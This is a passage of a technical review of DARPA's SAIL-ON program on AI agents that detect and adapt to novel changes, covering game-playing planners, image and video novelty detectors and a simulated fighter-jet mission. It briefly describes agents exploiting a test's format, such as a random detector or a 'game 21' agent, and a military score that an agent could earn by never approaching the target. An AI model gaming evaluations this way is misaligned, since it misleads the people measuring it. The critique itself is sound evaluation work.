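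The small number of normal games also limits what a user can learn from the false-alarm rate. Two false alarms in 300 trials of about 15 normal games each is roughly one per 2,250 games. That is good for these trials, but if a real change came only once in 100,000 games, a system with that rate would give dozens of false alarms for every correct one.

The scores for novelty 15, a hazard, show why the program needed more than one standard of comparison. Agent B had an NRP of 0.12 in the 2022 version, which means it scored about 14 percent of what the baseline had scored in the normal game. Its ANRP was 0.74, which means it scored nearly three times as much as the baseline in the last ten games. Together, these numbers imply that the baseline had dropped to about 5 percent of its normal score. Agent B lost most of its score but still coped much better than the baseline, which could not adapt.

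It is less clear whether Agent B adapted. Pinto and colleagues interpret the 0.74 as adaptation, but the agent's DNRP was 0.50, so it played no better in the last ten changed games than in the first ten. It also needed more than eight games on average to raise an alarm. If the alarm had triggered the useful change in behavior, the agent should have played worse in most of the first ten games than in the last ten. It may have adjusted before it was confident enough to raise an alarm, or its usual play may have suited the changed game. Holder and colleagues found that some SAIL-ON agents held up without adapting because their approach did not depend on the details that changed.

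Agent A had the opposite problem on the same novelty. It correctly detected the change in 84 percent of trials, with an average delay of about nine games, almost as quickly as Agent B, but it scored 0.00 on all three performance measures. Agent B and the baseline also diverged on novelty 14, a bonus novelty that gave a better player an opportunity to score. The baseline lost about half its score, while Agent B reached about 92 percent of the baseline's old score, nearly twice what the baseline scored in the changed games.

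When an agent detects nothing and scores badly, a trial of this kind can't show whether it would have coped if told about the change. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design to test language models on software tasks, but adds a version in which the instructions disclose the change. The difference between an agent's results in the two versions indicates how much of its poor performance came from failing to identify the change.

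### The cost of secrecy

Holder and colleagues consider the firewall essential even though it made peer review harder. The Angry Birds results, for example, identify the 18 novelties only by number and the two agents only by letter. A reader who doesn't know what novelty 15 did to the game cannot judge whether keeping 14 percent of the old score was an achievement or whether a simple change of tactics would have recovered much more.

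An agent might also correctly notice a fault in the simulator before the evaluators had introduced a novelty, and its alarm would count as false. Musliner and colleagues include the question "Simulation Bug or Novelty?" among their lessons. The evaluators could check the simulator's code, but the agent's designers had no list of the planned changes to compare with a suspicious event.

The case for accepting these costs is that even a small leak can make a test of novelty much easier. Scheirer points out that the number of possible novelties is unlimited, so a detector has an enormous space to search, and any information about the test shrinks that space. If a team learned that all the Monopoly novelties involved dice, for example, it could build an agent that monitored only dice. Besides a firewall like SAIL-ON's, Scheirer recommends four safeguards:

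- Designers get a large enough set of practice novelties, none of which appear in the test.
- Evaluators state clearly everything that counts as known. Otherwise nobody can separate harmless novelties from those an agent has to handle.
- Designers build the detector to look for novelty in general, without guessing a list of likely changes.
- The range of possible novelties is too large for anyone to write rules for most of them.

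SAIL-ON followed some of this advice better than the rest. The very small set of examples that Musliner and colleagues describe was a weak basis for debugging, but it also revealed little about the secret novelties. A library of 45 to 50 Monopoly novelties is small enough that a team with the list could write rules for all of them. Each release of used novelties left fewer secret and showed teams more of what the evaluators tended to invent.

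The random detector and the "game 21" agent exploit the format of the test, which none of these measures conceals. More normal games, a wider range of change points and more trials without novelty would reduce that weakness. Evaluators could make all three changes without revealing any novelties, and outsiders could check the changes.

Secrecy was probably worth its drawbacks during the program, since testing agents built for a known list of changes would not have answered DARPA's original question. After the last test, evaluators can publish the novelties and game logs so that reviewers can rerun the old agents. The published novelties would no longer provide a blind test for new agents, however, so someone would have to keep inventing more. *Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?*, a USC Viterbi article about the 2024 paper by Kejriwal and colleagues, reports that they want the field to adopt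 "red team-blue team" evaluation, in which one group sets challenges and another tries to withstand them.

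## What game-playing agents achieved

SAIL-ON's interactive tests used Monopoly, CartPole, Angry Birds, the Minecraft-based game Polycraft, and VizDoom, a research platform built on the shooting game Doom. The best-documented agents for these games rely on planning. A planner works from an explicit model of the game, which lists each available action, its preconditions and its effects. When a rule changes, the agent may only have to correct one entry in the model.

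The main alternative to planning is reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Its knowledge of the rules is spread over many connection weights, so a change to one rule can require a lot of retraining. Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023), in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*, use this contrast to argue that planning agents can adapt after fewer observations.

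### A Monopoly agent that looks one move ahead

Arizona State University and Tufts University built a Monopoly agent that considers only its next move. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* explains that dice, cards and opponents' decisions create too many possible futures to search, and that the evaluators limited each game to three hours. The team also ruled out training a large neural network in advance because it did not know which changes the agent would face.

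For each possible move, the agent works out the resulting position *s* and calculates its value:

V(*s*) = M_assets + R_short + R_long + M_monopoly

- M_assets is the value of the agent's unmortgaged properties.
- R_short is the rent the agent expects to collect over the next five turns minus the rent it expects to pay. Each rent counts in proportion to the chance that a player will land on the property.
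- R_long is the same difference over five full circuits of the board, on the assumption that players land on all properties equally often.
- M_monopoly is the rent the agent could earn by completing and developing its most promising color group. The formula halves this rent for each property in the group that the agent does not yet own.

The agent rules out moves that would leave it too little cash to survive a bad card or the highest rent it could face in the next round. It then makes the move with the highest value.

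Rents, group sizes and similar quantities are inputs to the formula. The simulator reports some of them directly, so the agent can use a new rent as soon as it appears. The agent has to infer others from what happens in the game, such as how much it receives when it sells a property.

The agent also has to infer the odds of the dice. It represents its uncertainty with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe beliefs about a set of probabilities that add up to one, and uses the most probable values as its estimate. In practice, this means adding some imaginary rolls to the real ones:

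*p_i* = (*n_i* + *c_i*) / (*N* + *C*)

Here *n_i* is the number of real rolls that showed face *i*, *c_i* is the number of imaginary rolls of that face, and *N* and *C* are the totals.

Suppose the agent starts with 10 imaginary rolls of each face, 60 in all, and the evaluators load the dice so that half of all rolls are sixes. If the next 60 rolls include 30 sixes, the agent's estimated probability of a six rises from 1/6 to (30 + 10) / (60 + 60), or 1/3. Its estimated chance of a double six rises from 1/36 to 1/9. If an opponent stands 12 spaces before one of the agent's properties, the agent now expects four times as much rent from that opponent's next roll. After 600 rolls with 300 sixes, the estimate is 310/660, or 47 percent. The agent would learn more slowly if it started with more imaginary rolls or kept counting real rolls from before the change. With fewer imaginary rolls, it would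 overreact to ordinary luck.

The evaluators compared the agent with other SAIL-ON teams' agents in the 100-game trials against three baseline opponents. Each pair of figures in the table gives the agent's result, then the best result of any rival. The rivals' best detector and best player may have come from different teams.

| Change | Trials correctly detected | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76% / 64% |
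| New classes, easy | 40% / 20% | 71% / 58% |
| New classes, medium | 47% / 20% | 65% / 62% |
| New classes, hard | 48% / 24% | 29% / 43% |
| Changed attributes, easy | 90% / 80% | 70% / 62% |
| Changed attributes, medium | 90% / 90% | 94% / 69% |
| Changed attributes, hard | 75% / 20% | 62% / 46% |
| Changed representations, easy | 52% / 3% | 75% / 58% |
| Changed representations, medium | 32% / 13% | 78% / 51% |
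| Changed representations, hard | 32% / 20% | 82% / 68% |

The agent won more games than any rival in eight of the nine changed settings. The exception was the hard group of new classes, which covers additions such as new kinds of property or action. The agent won 29 percent of games there, close to the roughly 25 percent that an average player wins in a four-player game. Its formula has inputs for a new rent or board position but may have none for a new kind of action.

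The team attributes these results partly to how well the agent adjusts to novelty. The table does not establish that, because the agent was already the strongest player in the normal game, where it led the best rival by 13 percentage points. Its lead averaged 12 points over the nine changed settings, so most of its advantage may simply be good play. *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling* (2023) later described Monopoly agents that use logical rules to detect and characterize changes, and reported high detection rates.

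### Agents that revise their model of the game

Some changes require an agent to reconsider what its actions do. Musliner and colleagues designed OpenMIND to form hypotheses about such changes and test them by acting. It uses an existing planner, Metric-FF, and models the game as a set of operators, each describing an action and its conditions, effects and cost.

OpenMIND starts from an unexpected observation, such as a failed plan or an unfamiliar object, then generates possible explanations and links them to predictions it can check. In Polycraft, for example, the agent breaks trees into logs to make a pogo stick, which takes less effort with an axe. When an axe appears, OpenMIND can create a new operator for breaking a tree with it and compare the effort required with that of the old method. If using the axe takes less effort, the agent prefers the new operator.

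It can also test whether to make an axe before starting the usual task. In this game, making one takes more effort than it can save, so the best response is to use an axe if one is available but ignore the recipe.

OpenMIND also has cruder responses. If it repeatedly fails to break a block, it stops trying to break that block. It can try to remove an unfamiliar object that seems to be in the way. As a last resort, if an Angry Birds game continues after all the visible pigs are gone, it shoots at anything.

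Musliner and colleagues reported that OpenMIND's results were generally improving at months 12 and 18 of the program. They concluded that very general strategies could handle a change in the game without explaining it. For example, an agent can stop hitting an unbreakable block without knowing why it won't break.

HYDRA, which Mohan and colleagues built for CartPole, Angry Birds and Polycraft, goes further toward an explanation. It describes each game in PDDL+, a planning language that can represent both continuous processes, such as a bird's flight, and individual events, such as a collision. The agent can therefore predict how the game should unfold before it acts.

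Several monitors compare these predictions with what happens. One looks for objects that the agent cannot recognize. Another, used in Angry Birds, compares the reward from a shot with the prediction of a neural network trained on normal games. A third measures how far the game departs from the plan:

*C* = (1 / *n*) × Σ γ^*i* × distance(observed state *i*, predicted state *i*)

Here *n* is the length of the recorded sequence, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later states. Small errors in sensing and rounding accumulate over time and could otherwise dominate the score.

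Suppose γ is 0.9 and the observed states in a CartPole game differ from the predicted ones by 0, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.06. The score is (0 + 0.009 + 0.024 + 0.044) / 4, or about 0.019. HYDRA's threshold for CartPole is 0.009, so the agent would begin to repair its model. Angry Birds uses a different score, with a threshold of 10, because the model of that game is less accurate. The score adds 50 for each pig whose survival the agent predicted wrongly, plus the error in the bird's predicted maximum height. HYDRA declares a novelty based on this score only after more than three consecutive games with scores above the threshold.

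The repair is a search over possible changes to the model:

1. HYDRA starts with its current model, the plan it followed and the record of what happened.
2. It applies a small change, such as adding a fixed amount to the value for gravity.
3. It simulates the same plan with the changed model and recalculates *C*.
4. It tries further changes and combinations of changes until *C* falls below the threshold.
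5. It uses the repaired model to plan its next actions.

A person can inspect the repair because it consists of changes to named quantities, but the explanation it gives may be wrong. In CartPole, a heavier cart and a weaker push produce nearly the same motion, so the recorded game may not distinguish them. The agent could play well with either explanation, but an engineer who wanted to fix the cart would need to know which was right.

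Mohan and colleagues report that HYDRA adapted quickly, with few interactions, to certain types of novelty. *Learning to Operate in Open Worlds by Adapting Planning Models* (Piotrowski, Stern and colleagues, 2023) reached a similar conclusion from earlier tests on CartPole alone. HYDRA's search can find only changes that its list of modifications can express. Designers choose which quantities the search may alter, and they set the thresholds and rules for declaring a novelty in each game. The architecture works across domains, but experts must still prepare it for each new one.

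Goel and colleagues (2024) combined planning with learning in a neurosymbolic architecture, which joins explicit symbols and rules to neural networks. According to Holder and colleagues, it includes a planner, reinforcement learning, computer vision and counterfactual reasoning, which considers what would have happened under different conditions. When events differ from what the planner predicted, the agent looks for a change and adapts. The planner can reuse what still works, and the learning component can acquire a missing skill. Holder and colleagues say that extensive tests in Polycraft showed the strengths of this approach, but their summary gives no scores.

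Coltrane treats the model as a computer program. It proposes changes to that program using probabilistic program synthesis, an automated search for code that probably explains the observations (Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025, *Coltrane*). According to Holder and colleagues, it looks for minimal changes.

Suppose a Monopoly player who passes Go receives $100 instead of $200. The system could revise its model of the rules by lowering the payment to $100, or by keeping the $200 payment and adding a $100 tax for passing Go. Both versions predict the first observation. Lowering the payment is the smaller edit and a reasonable first choice, and later observations can show whether a separate tax exists.

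Coltrane then plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. Coltrane also adapts the rules of thumb that guide this search. The Arizona State and Tufts team had considered the method impractical for Monopoly, so the two groups made different judgments about how to use limited computing time.

Loyall and colleagues tested Coltrane on changes to Monopoly and VizDoom. They say a formal external evaluation and their own demonstrations showed that Coltrane accurately characterized "interesting forms of novelty". Characterizing a change accurately is different from playing well after it, so this supports Coltrane's method of finding explanations more directly than it supports any claim about recovery.

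### Reinforcement learning and people in Angry Birds

The planning teams mostly tested their agents against other programs. *NovPhy* compares agents with people as well as with reinforcement learning. Its Angry Birds tasks combine eight novelties, one from each type in SAIL-ON's hierarchy, with five physical situations, such as rolling an object into a pig or dropping one on it. The novelties include a fan, a magnetic object, reversed gravity and a slingshot on the opposite side of the screen. The designers built all 40 combinations so that the earlier solution fails and the player has to work with the novelty.

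The 47 volunteers were 20 to 35 years old and had little or no experience with the game. Each played ten trials of one to four normal tasks followed by four changed ones. The agents played 40 trials of every combination, with 1 to 40 normal tasks followed by 40 changed ones.

The reinforcement-learning agents came in three versions. All used a network that estimates the future reward from each action, either a standard design called DQN or a "relational" design with a module for relations between objects. One version kept its original training, another continued to train on the changed tasks, and a third used NAPPING, an added component for rapid adaptation. The learning agents were told when the change arrived, so the experiment did not test whether they could detect it.

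The pass rates below cover the last two changed tasks for people and the last 20 for agents. All figures are averages over the eight novelties.

| Player | Trials correctly detected | Late changed tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 84% |
| DQN, original training | not tested | 15% |
| DQN, continued training | not tested | 19% |
| DQN with NAPPING | not tested | 44% |
| Relational, original training | not tested | 13% |
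| Relational, continued training | not tested | 16% |
| Relational with NAPPING | not tested | 44% |
| Datalab, fixed strategies | 45% | 10% |
| Eagle's Wing, fixed strategies | 45% | 13% |
| Pig Shooter, fixed strategy | 15% | 1% |
| Random shots | 28% | 2% |

Continued training raised the two networks' pass rates by only three or four percentage points, even though the agents were warned when the game changed. Forty tasks gave them too little practice. Agents with NAPPING did much better, which suggests that the other agents' method of adapting held them back more than any lack of warning did.

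Another agent, Naive Adapt, searched for a combination of target, trajectory and delay that worked, and reused that combination until it stopped working. It passed 18 percent of late tasks, about as many as the networks that continued training.

Part of the gap between the agents and people comes from the trajectory planner the learning agents used to aim, which was designed for normal conditions. These agents passed almost no tasks when the slingshot moved to the other side or gravity reversed. On the other novelties, the DQN agent with NAPPING passed 58 percent of tasks and people passed 80 percent. That gap is still large, but the overall averages make the learning method look weaker than it is.

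The agents with NAPPING did slightly better than people on the magnetic objects, with late pass rates of 75 and 72 percent against people's 69 percent. But the agents had 40 changed tasks to practice on, while people had four, and the agents did not match people after the same number of attempts.

People also usually detected changes in the first changed task, but the comparison has some biases in their favor. The experimenters asked after every task whether anything was new, which encouraged the volunteers to look for changes. Each trial also had at most four normal tasks, so there were few chances for a false alarm.

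The three agents with fixed strategies detected changes by monitoring their pass rates. This works poorly for an agent that fails most normal tasks, because its pass rate can't fall much further. The agent also has to fail several tasks before it can raise an alarm. In the trials where Datalab correctly detected a change, it needed about eight changed tasks on average to do so. The reported figures probably overstate these agents' performance a little, because the researchers compared several detection settings and reported the highest-scoring one for each agent.

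### Did agents need to detect the change?

In 2025, Holder and colleagues drew lessons from SAIL-ON's three major evaluations. They found that agents' performance after a change did not depend directly on detecting it accurately. Agents could succeed through a mixture of adaptation and resilience, which is the ability to hold up without adapting. They also found that the teams' methods for characterizing novelty did not significantly improve adaptation.

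Loyall, the first author of *Coltrane*, helped write the article, so the group had no obvious reason to play down characterization. But the article does not include the scores behind these lessons, so the lessons can be only partly checked, against the agents' own papers.

In Monopoly, the agent's detection rate was only weakly related to its win rate. It detected 90 percent of easy attribute changes and won 70 percent of games after them, but it detected only 32 percent of medium representation changes and won 78 percent. Across the nine changed settings, the correlation between the two rates is about 0.17, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. This is a rough check because the changes also made the game easier or harder.

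Some of the agent's success probably came from using current values, whether or not it reported anything new. If a property moves, the agent can calculate rents from the new position without reporting the change. SAIL-ON's detection score measured the reports, so an agent with an up-to-date internal model could still score low.

A better test compares players who face the same change and differ only in whether they notice it. *NovPhy* allows this comparison for people in a few of its 40 combinations. In one, an upward air current became stronger, but players only had to adjust their aim slightly. People who missed the change performed about as well as those who noticed it. In another, the current began to push objects down instead of up, and players had to roll an object in a considerably different way. Those who missed this change did significantly worse.

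In five combinations, people who took longer to detect the change also passed fewer of the last two tasks, with correlations between −0.6 and −0.7. Only about 12 people played each combination, and with dozens of comparisons, some will look significant by chance. Skilled players may also have been better at both noticing the change and adapting to it. Still, the results are consistent with the idea that a player can do without detection when the old approach almost works, but needs it more when the right action is very different.

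HYDRA's design also limits how far the lesson applies. The agent repairs its model only after its monitors and decision rules detect a novelty, so detection matters more for agents built this way than for agents that update their models continuously.

Musliner and colleagues concluded that some random variation in OpenMIND's behavior would have overcome certain obstacles without the agent having to detect them or respond to them specifically. For example, if a new structure blocks the usual shot in Angry Birds, an agent that varies its aim may get around it by accident.

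The reinforcement-learning results show how narrow such resilience can be. With its original training, the DQN agent passed 65 percent of late tasks when an object was a different color, but only 0 to 27 percent on the other seven novelties. The agent coped with the color change, which didn't affect the physics, but not with changes to the forces and positions its shots depended on.

Holder and colleagues conclude that agents have to divide their effort between detecting change and accommodating it. When HYDRA sees an unknown object in Angry Birds, for example, it shoots a bird at the object, and that bird may not hit a pig. Skipping this investigation can be sensible if the goal is a high score. But an operator may want the agent to detect changes, because an agent that copes without noticing a change cannot warn anyone that conditions have become unusual.

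### Did agents need to know what had changed?

The finding on characterization seems at first to conflict with how HYDRA and Coltrane work, because both agents adapt partly by using their account of the change to plan. For example, if HYDRA finds that gravity has weakened, it can calculate a new trajectory.

The difference may arise because "characterization" covers more than one activity. In SAIL-ON's final phase, agents also had to describe novelties using the program's hierarchy, in a language agreed with the evaluators. A label such as "environment" may be correct for a change in gravity, but it does not give the new strength. An agent could therefore get better at naming the type of change without getting better at playing.

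By contrast, some of OpenMIND's simplest responses worked without an explanation. If a tool lowers the cost of an action, the agent can use it without knowing which of its properties is responsible. Such responses are quick to apply and depend less on an accurate theory, but they may transfer poorly. For example, an agent that has only learned to avoid one block has no reason to expect trouble from another block of the same kind.

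An experiment could separate these possibilities by testing the same agent on the same changes under three conditions: with no description of the novelty, with its type from the hierarchy, and with the exact new rule. If performance improved only with the exact rule, characterization would be useful but the hierarchy too coarse. If performance did not improve in either case, the agent would be unable to use the information. *NovPhy* told its learning agents when a change had happened, but not what it was.

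Without such a comparison, the safest reading of Holder and colleagues' lesson is that the program's characterization methods added little to the agents' scores in these tests. Understanding a change may still be important, because the people who maintain a system may need an explanation even when the agent can recover without one.

### The limits of one lasting change

SAIL-ON's trials could show that a particular agent recovered from a particular change, and how many attempts it needed. But limiting each trial to one lasting change made the problem simpler. Mohan and colleagues defend the limit by pointing to the diagnosis of faulty machines, where two independent faults are much less likely than one. If each of a machine's 20 parts has an independent 1 percent chance of failing, the probability of exactly one failure is about 17 percent, and of exactly two about 1.6 percent. Combinations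 of faults are also much harder to identify.

Changes often have a common cause, so the assumption that they are independent can fail. A storm can reduce visibility, make the ground slippery and alter other drivers' behavior at the same time. An agent that repairs only one quantity in its model might attribute all these effects to that quantity. The model could fit the first few observations and fail as soon as the storm eased. Testing an agent on a single lasting change cannot show whether it can separate several causes or notice that normal conditions have returned.

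Some later work relaxes this restriction. *Curiosity-Driven Imagination* (2025) tested a robot-manipulation system on a sequence of novelties. A neural network learns the detailed effects of the robot's movements and encourages the robot to explore unfamiliar ones, while a symbolic model lets it plan with newly discovered actions. A sequence of changes can test whether skills learned after one change help or interfere with adapting to the next. SAIL-ON's resets prevented such tests.

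Failure also does little harm in a game. An Angry Birds agent can lose eight games before it detects a change, OpenMIND can shoot at random when it has no other strategy left to try, and HYDRA's character in Polycraft picks up unfamiliar objects. These are reasonable ways to gather information when the next game starts afresh, but a vehicle should not have to crash several times to learn that its brakes have weakened. SAIL-ON's adaptation scores measured success at the task, so they revealed little about the harm an agent might cause while learning.

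The games also supplied a score or a clear condition for winning, and the agents' goals stayed the same. Musliner and colleagues state that the novelties were in the domain and did not include new goals. Mohan and colleagues use a list of novelties that includes a change in the agent's purpose, but none of their three games had an example. The trials therefore tested whether agents could keep pursuing a given objective under new conditions. They could not show whether an agent had learned the wrong objective in training, because the designers had written the objective into the planners and the game kept giving the learners their rewards.

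## Tests on images, video and a simulated military mission

An agent in Angry Birds can shoot at an unfamiliar object and observe the result, but an image classifier cannot move closer to an object in a photograph or look at it from another side. The classifier also cannot work out what people call a new object, so someone has to supply the label.

In *A Representation Analysis of Image Anomaly Detection*, Dietterich (2021) describes a typical case, a classifier that sorts photographs of small animals from freshwater streams. The counts help people assess the health of the streams. The classifier is about 90 percent accurate on 54 classes, but that figure leaves out animals outside those classes, which an ordinary classifier would mislabel.

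Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues (2022), in *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World*, set out the usual sequence for handling such cases:

1. *Feature extraction.* A neural network converts the image or video into a list of numbers called features, each of which responds to some pattern.
2. *Classification.* A second component uses the features to choose among the known classes.
3. *Novelty detection.* The system decides whether the input belongs to none of these classes.
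4. *Clustering.* The system groups the inputs it has rejected. Each group becomes a possible new class with a stand-in name such as "unknown 1".
5. *Incremental learning.* People label some of the inputs, and the system adds the new classes to those it already knows.

The later steps depend on the first, because clustering cannot separate two unfamiliar activities if the features do not capture the difference between them.

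### Detecting new kinds of object

A classifier usually calculates a score, or logit, for each known class *k* as a weighted sum of the features *z*:

logit_*k* = Σ *w_kj* × *z_j*

A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one across the known classes. The obvious way to detect novelty is to reject any image whose highest probability is below some threshold. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) found that this helped somewhat but did not deal with "fooling images", which look meaningless to people but receive a confident label.

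Softmax also discards useful information, because it depends only on the differences between logits. With two classes, logits of 12 and 4 give the first class a probability of 99.97 percent, and so do logits of 2 and −6, even though the second pair indicates a much weaker match to the first class.

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022), a DARPA-funded study, compared four novelty scores. Two were the largest logit and the largest softmax probability. The third, DICE, keeps only the tenth of the weights that contribute most. The fourth, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an image's features lie from the average features of the nearest known class. The table gives the chance that each score ranks a random novel image as more novel than a random familiar one. Guessing would give 0.50.

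| Images (known / novel classes) | Largest logit | Largest probability | DICE | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (6 / 4) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-100 (10 / 10) | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| ImageNette (6 / 4) | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet, easy (1,000 / 1,000) | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| ImageNet, hard (1,000 / 1,000) | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.52 |

The largest logit was the best or matched the best on every set. The Mahalanobis distance, which uses all the features, did little better than guessing on most sets.

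### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer argue that these scores work mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features. A network learns features that help it tell the known classes apart. A new kind of object activates fewer of them, so even its highest logit tends to be low. The network may have no feature that responds to what is new about the object.

In their CIFAR-10 test, about ten features were active above a given level in the average image of a known class, compared with six in the average novel image. In a second experiment, they tested whether the missing activity came from the object or its background. They trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including dogs, boats and trains, and tested it on seven others, including cats, cars and sofas. They then blurred the object in each photograph of a known class and recorded which features changed.

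Features that are normally active when the known object is present accounted for most of the effect. In the image with the highest novelty score, they caused 6.2 points of a 7.5-point drop in the logit. Across the 857 novel images, they accounted for nearly all the variation in the score. In the novel images with the lowest scores, these features were more active than in an average image of the known class. An image of a cat could therefore go undetected as novel if it strongly activated the features the network had learned for dogs.

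The hypothesis implies several kinds of error:

- A new object beside a familiar one can go unnoticed, because the familiar object produces a high logit by itself. Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding each object first and scoring it separately. That would help only if the object finder also responds to unfamiliar things.
- A familiar object that is partly hidden can cause a false alarm. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the known objects, the score's chance of ranking a novel image above a known one fell from 0.67 to 0.54.
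- An attacker could alter an image of a new object to raise one of the logits. Dietterich and Guyer predicted that this would be easy but did not test it.

Models also tend to confidently mistake a new class for a known one that it closely resembles. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap". It matters for safety because the most dangerous novelty may be one that looks ordinary, such as a new type of missile launcher that resembles an old one.

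More varied training reduces these errors. Dietterich and Guyer trained one network on 10 classes and another on the same 10 plus 80 more. The score for detecting images from 10 classes that neither network had trained on rose from 0.76 to 0.89 with the extra training classes. All the classes came from the same data set, so the gain might be smaller for more unusual images. The novel images still activated fewer features than the known ones, so the extra classes improved the detector without changing how it worked.

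The evidence is convincing for ordinary classifiers of the kind Dietterich and Guyer tested. Their three predictions are weaker evidence than the blurring analysis, because other theories would also predict that hiding an object makes it harder to recognize and that more training data helps. Dietterich and Guyer expect only modest gains from methods that estimate a classifier's uncertainty using the same features, because a network cannot become uncertain about a difference that its features do not represent.

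### New activities in video

Prijatelj and colleagues tested the whole sequence on Kinetics, a public collection of video clips, each labeled with an activity. Larger versions have been released over the years, so the researchers could add new activities in roughly the order in which they joined the collection. The systems began with 409 activities, and the researchers added 309 more over ten stages. At each stage, a system first processed the new clips without labels. It then ranked the clips by priority for labeling, and the evaluators supplied 0, 50 or 100 percent of the labels.

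Prijatelj and colleagues froze the feature extractors, X3D and TimeSformer, after training on the first set of activities, then tried two kinds of classifier on top of them. One, a simple neural network, rejected clips with a low softmax probability but could not group them. The other, GMM FINCH, modeled each activity as a set of clusters and could form new clusters from rejected clips.

Accuracy was a poor measure of novelty detection because most clips showed known activities. In the training data for the sixth stage, for example, 34,287 clips showed known activities and 1,870 showed new ones, so a system that never reported anything new would have been right 95 percent of the time. With all the labels supplied, GMM FINCH behaved almost exactly like such a system. Its accuracy nearly equaled the share of known clips, while its scores on measures that correct for the imbalance were low.

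Clustering was also weak. Prijatelj and colleagues scored it with normalized mutual information, which is 0 when the groups give no information about the true activities and 1 when they match them perfectly. Most scores were below 0.1, and none exceeded 0.4. GMM FINCH without labels scored highest, but the comparison is not quite fair. For a system without labels, every activity added since the start still counts as unknown, so its clustering problem differs from that of a system that has learned the activities' names. GMM FINCH without labels also reacted fastest to new activities, possibly because it tended to label clips "unknown".

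Classification got worse over the ten stages even when the systems received every label, which Prijatelj and colleagues attribute to the fixed features. Features that separate the first 409 activities may not separate the next 309. The result fits the familiarity hypothesis, although the experiment did not test it.

Features that respond to more things may also make the system react to irrelevant changes, such as a dancer wearing a shirt of an unfamiliar color. Prijatelj and colleagues altered clips of known activities in six ways and found that inverting the colors or rotating the picture reduced accuracy most. A detector that raised an alarm for every rotated clip would correctly detect that the camera had moved but mistake this for a new activity.

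### New objects in whole scenes

Most image tests use photographs with one large object in the middle. Feeney, Schneider and colleagues (2022) instead used scenes from Polycraft to make *NovelCraft*, a set of images with 53 kinds of novelty, with SAIL-ON funding. They recorded the view from an agent's camera as the agent gathered materials and built a pogo stick. In some games they added a new object, such as a jukebox or a block of explosives, or changed the game with fences or a new kind of tree.

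The new object was often at the edge of the picture or partly hidden. Feeney and colleagues scored only frames in which it filled at least 1 percent of the image (about 655 of 65,536 pixels). They trained five detectors on more than 130,000 frames, treating five kinds of modified or unmodified game as the normal classes. They weighted the results as if a quarter of the test frames contained a novelty.

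The best overall ranking score was 0.75, which sounds respectable, but an operator has to choose a threshold. In 1,000 frames with 250 novelties, the results would be as follows:

| Aim | Best detector | Novel frames found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find 95% of novel frames | Autoencoder | 238 | 585 |
| Make at least 80% of alarms correct | Deep Ensemble | 7 | 1 |

The autoencoder compresses and reconstructs each image and treats a bad reconstruction as a sign of novelty. Deep Ensemble averages the predictions of five classifiers. With these results, neither detector would be much use to someone who had to act on its alarms, because the autoencoder would stop the agent in most normal frames and Deep Ensemble would miss 97 percent of the novelties.

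NDCC, the detector with the best overall ranking, uses the Mahalanobis distance, which did badly in Dietterich and Guyer's tests. NDCC trains its network to suit that measure by fitting the features of each known class to a bell-shaped distribution. Distance can therefore work better when the network is trained for it. Feeney and colleagues did not test the largest logit, so their results don't show whether it works better than distance.

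Detection improved when the researchers scored whole games instead of single frames. They used only changes that affected play, and they removed the names of new items from the game's data because an unknown name would have revealed the change. The best system combined the images with the game's record of positions and materials. At a threshold where 95 percent of its alarms were correct, it detected 75 percent of the changed games after an average of about 13 frames.

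That precision depended on the share of test games that contained a change, which the published rates imply was about 85 percent. The system raised a false alarm in 22 percent of normal games, so if only one game in 100 contained a change, about 3 percent of its alarms would be correct.

Feeney and colleagues also tested clustering. They gave the system labeled images of five classes, along with unlabeled images of those classes and five new ones, and told it how many classes were new. It correctly grouped 84 percent of the images from the familiar classes but only 42 percent of the images from the new classes, many of which it placed with the standard game.

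The agent that recorded the images navigated with the game's data, not the camera, so it never turned to examine an odd object. Feeney and colleagues suggest that future agents could do this, because an object may look odd only from some sides. This would give them some of the freedom to investigate that game-playing agents had.

### The military scenario

DARPA's plan called for the program to culminate in a military application. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* describes the first version, called Scenario Zero. An AI agent controls a fighter jet that must destroy an ammunition store without being shot down by two nearby missile launchers. The simulation runs in AFSIM (the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration and Modeling), and software called SOLVE sets up series of battles and inserts the changes.

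The designers adapted all eight types in SAIL-ON's hierarchy. For example, a civilian town could appear near the target (objects), a launcher could gain range (agents) or become mobile (actions), and an enemy fighter could arrive mid-mission (events). The boundaries between types were not always clear. A target that had become harder to destroy counted as a new interaction in Scenario Zero but as a new relation in a later experiment.

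An agent could earn one of three scores in each battle:

- 1 for destroying the target within the time limit without losing an aircraft.
- 0.5 for leaving the target intact but losing no aircraft within the time limit.
- 0 for losing aircraft without destroying the target, or for exceeding the time limit.

The designers interpreted a score of 0.5 as a sign that the agent had detected the change and understood it well enough to justify aborting. Credit for stopping is a useful addition to such tests, and alignment researchers also want systems that stop when unsure. But the score depends only on the outcome of the battle, so an agent that never approached the target would score 0.5 every time, whether or not it had detected a change.

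The scoring also sets a low bar for attacking. If *p*_win is the chance of scoring 1 and *p*_fail the chance of scoring 0, the expected score for attacking is:

0.5 + 0.5 × (*p*_win − *p*_fail)

Attacking therefore beats aborting whenever success is more likely than failure, even if the chance of success is only 51 percent. A commander who valued the aircraft more than the target would want a higher chance of success.

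### How a planning agent did in the simulator

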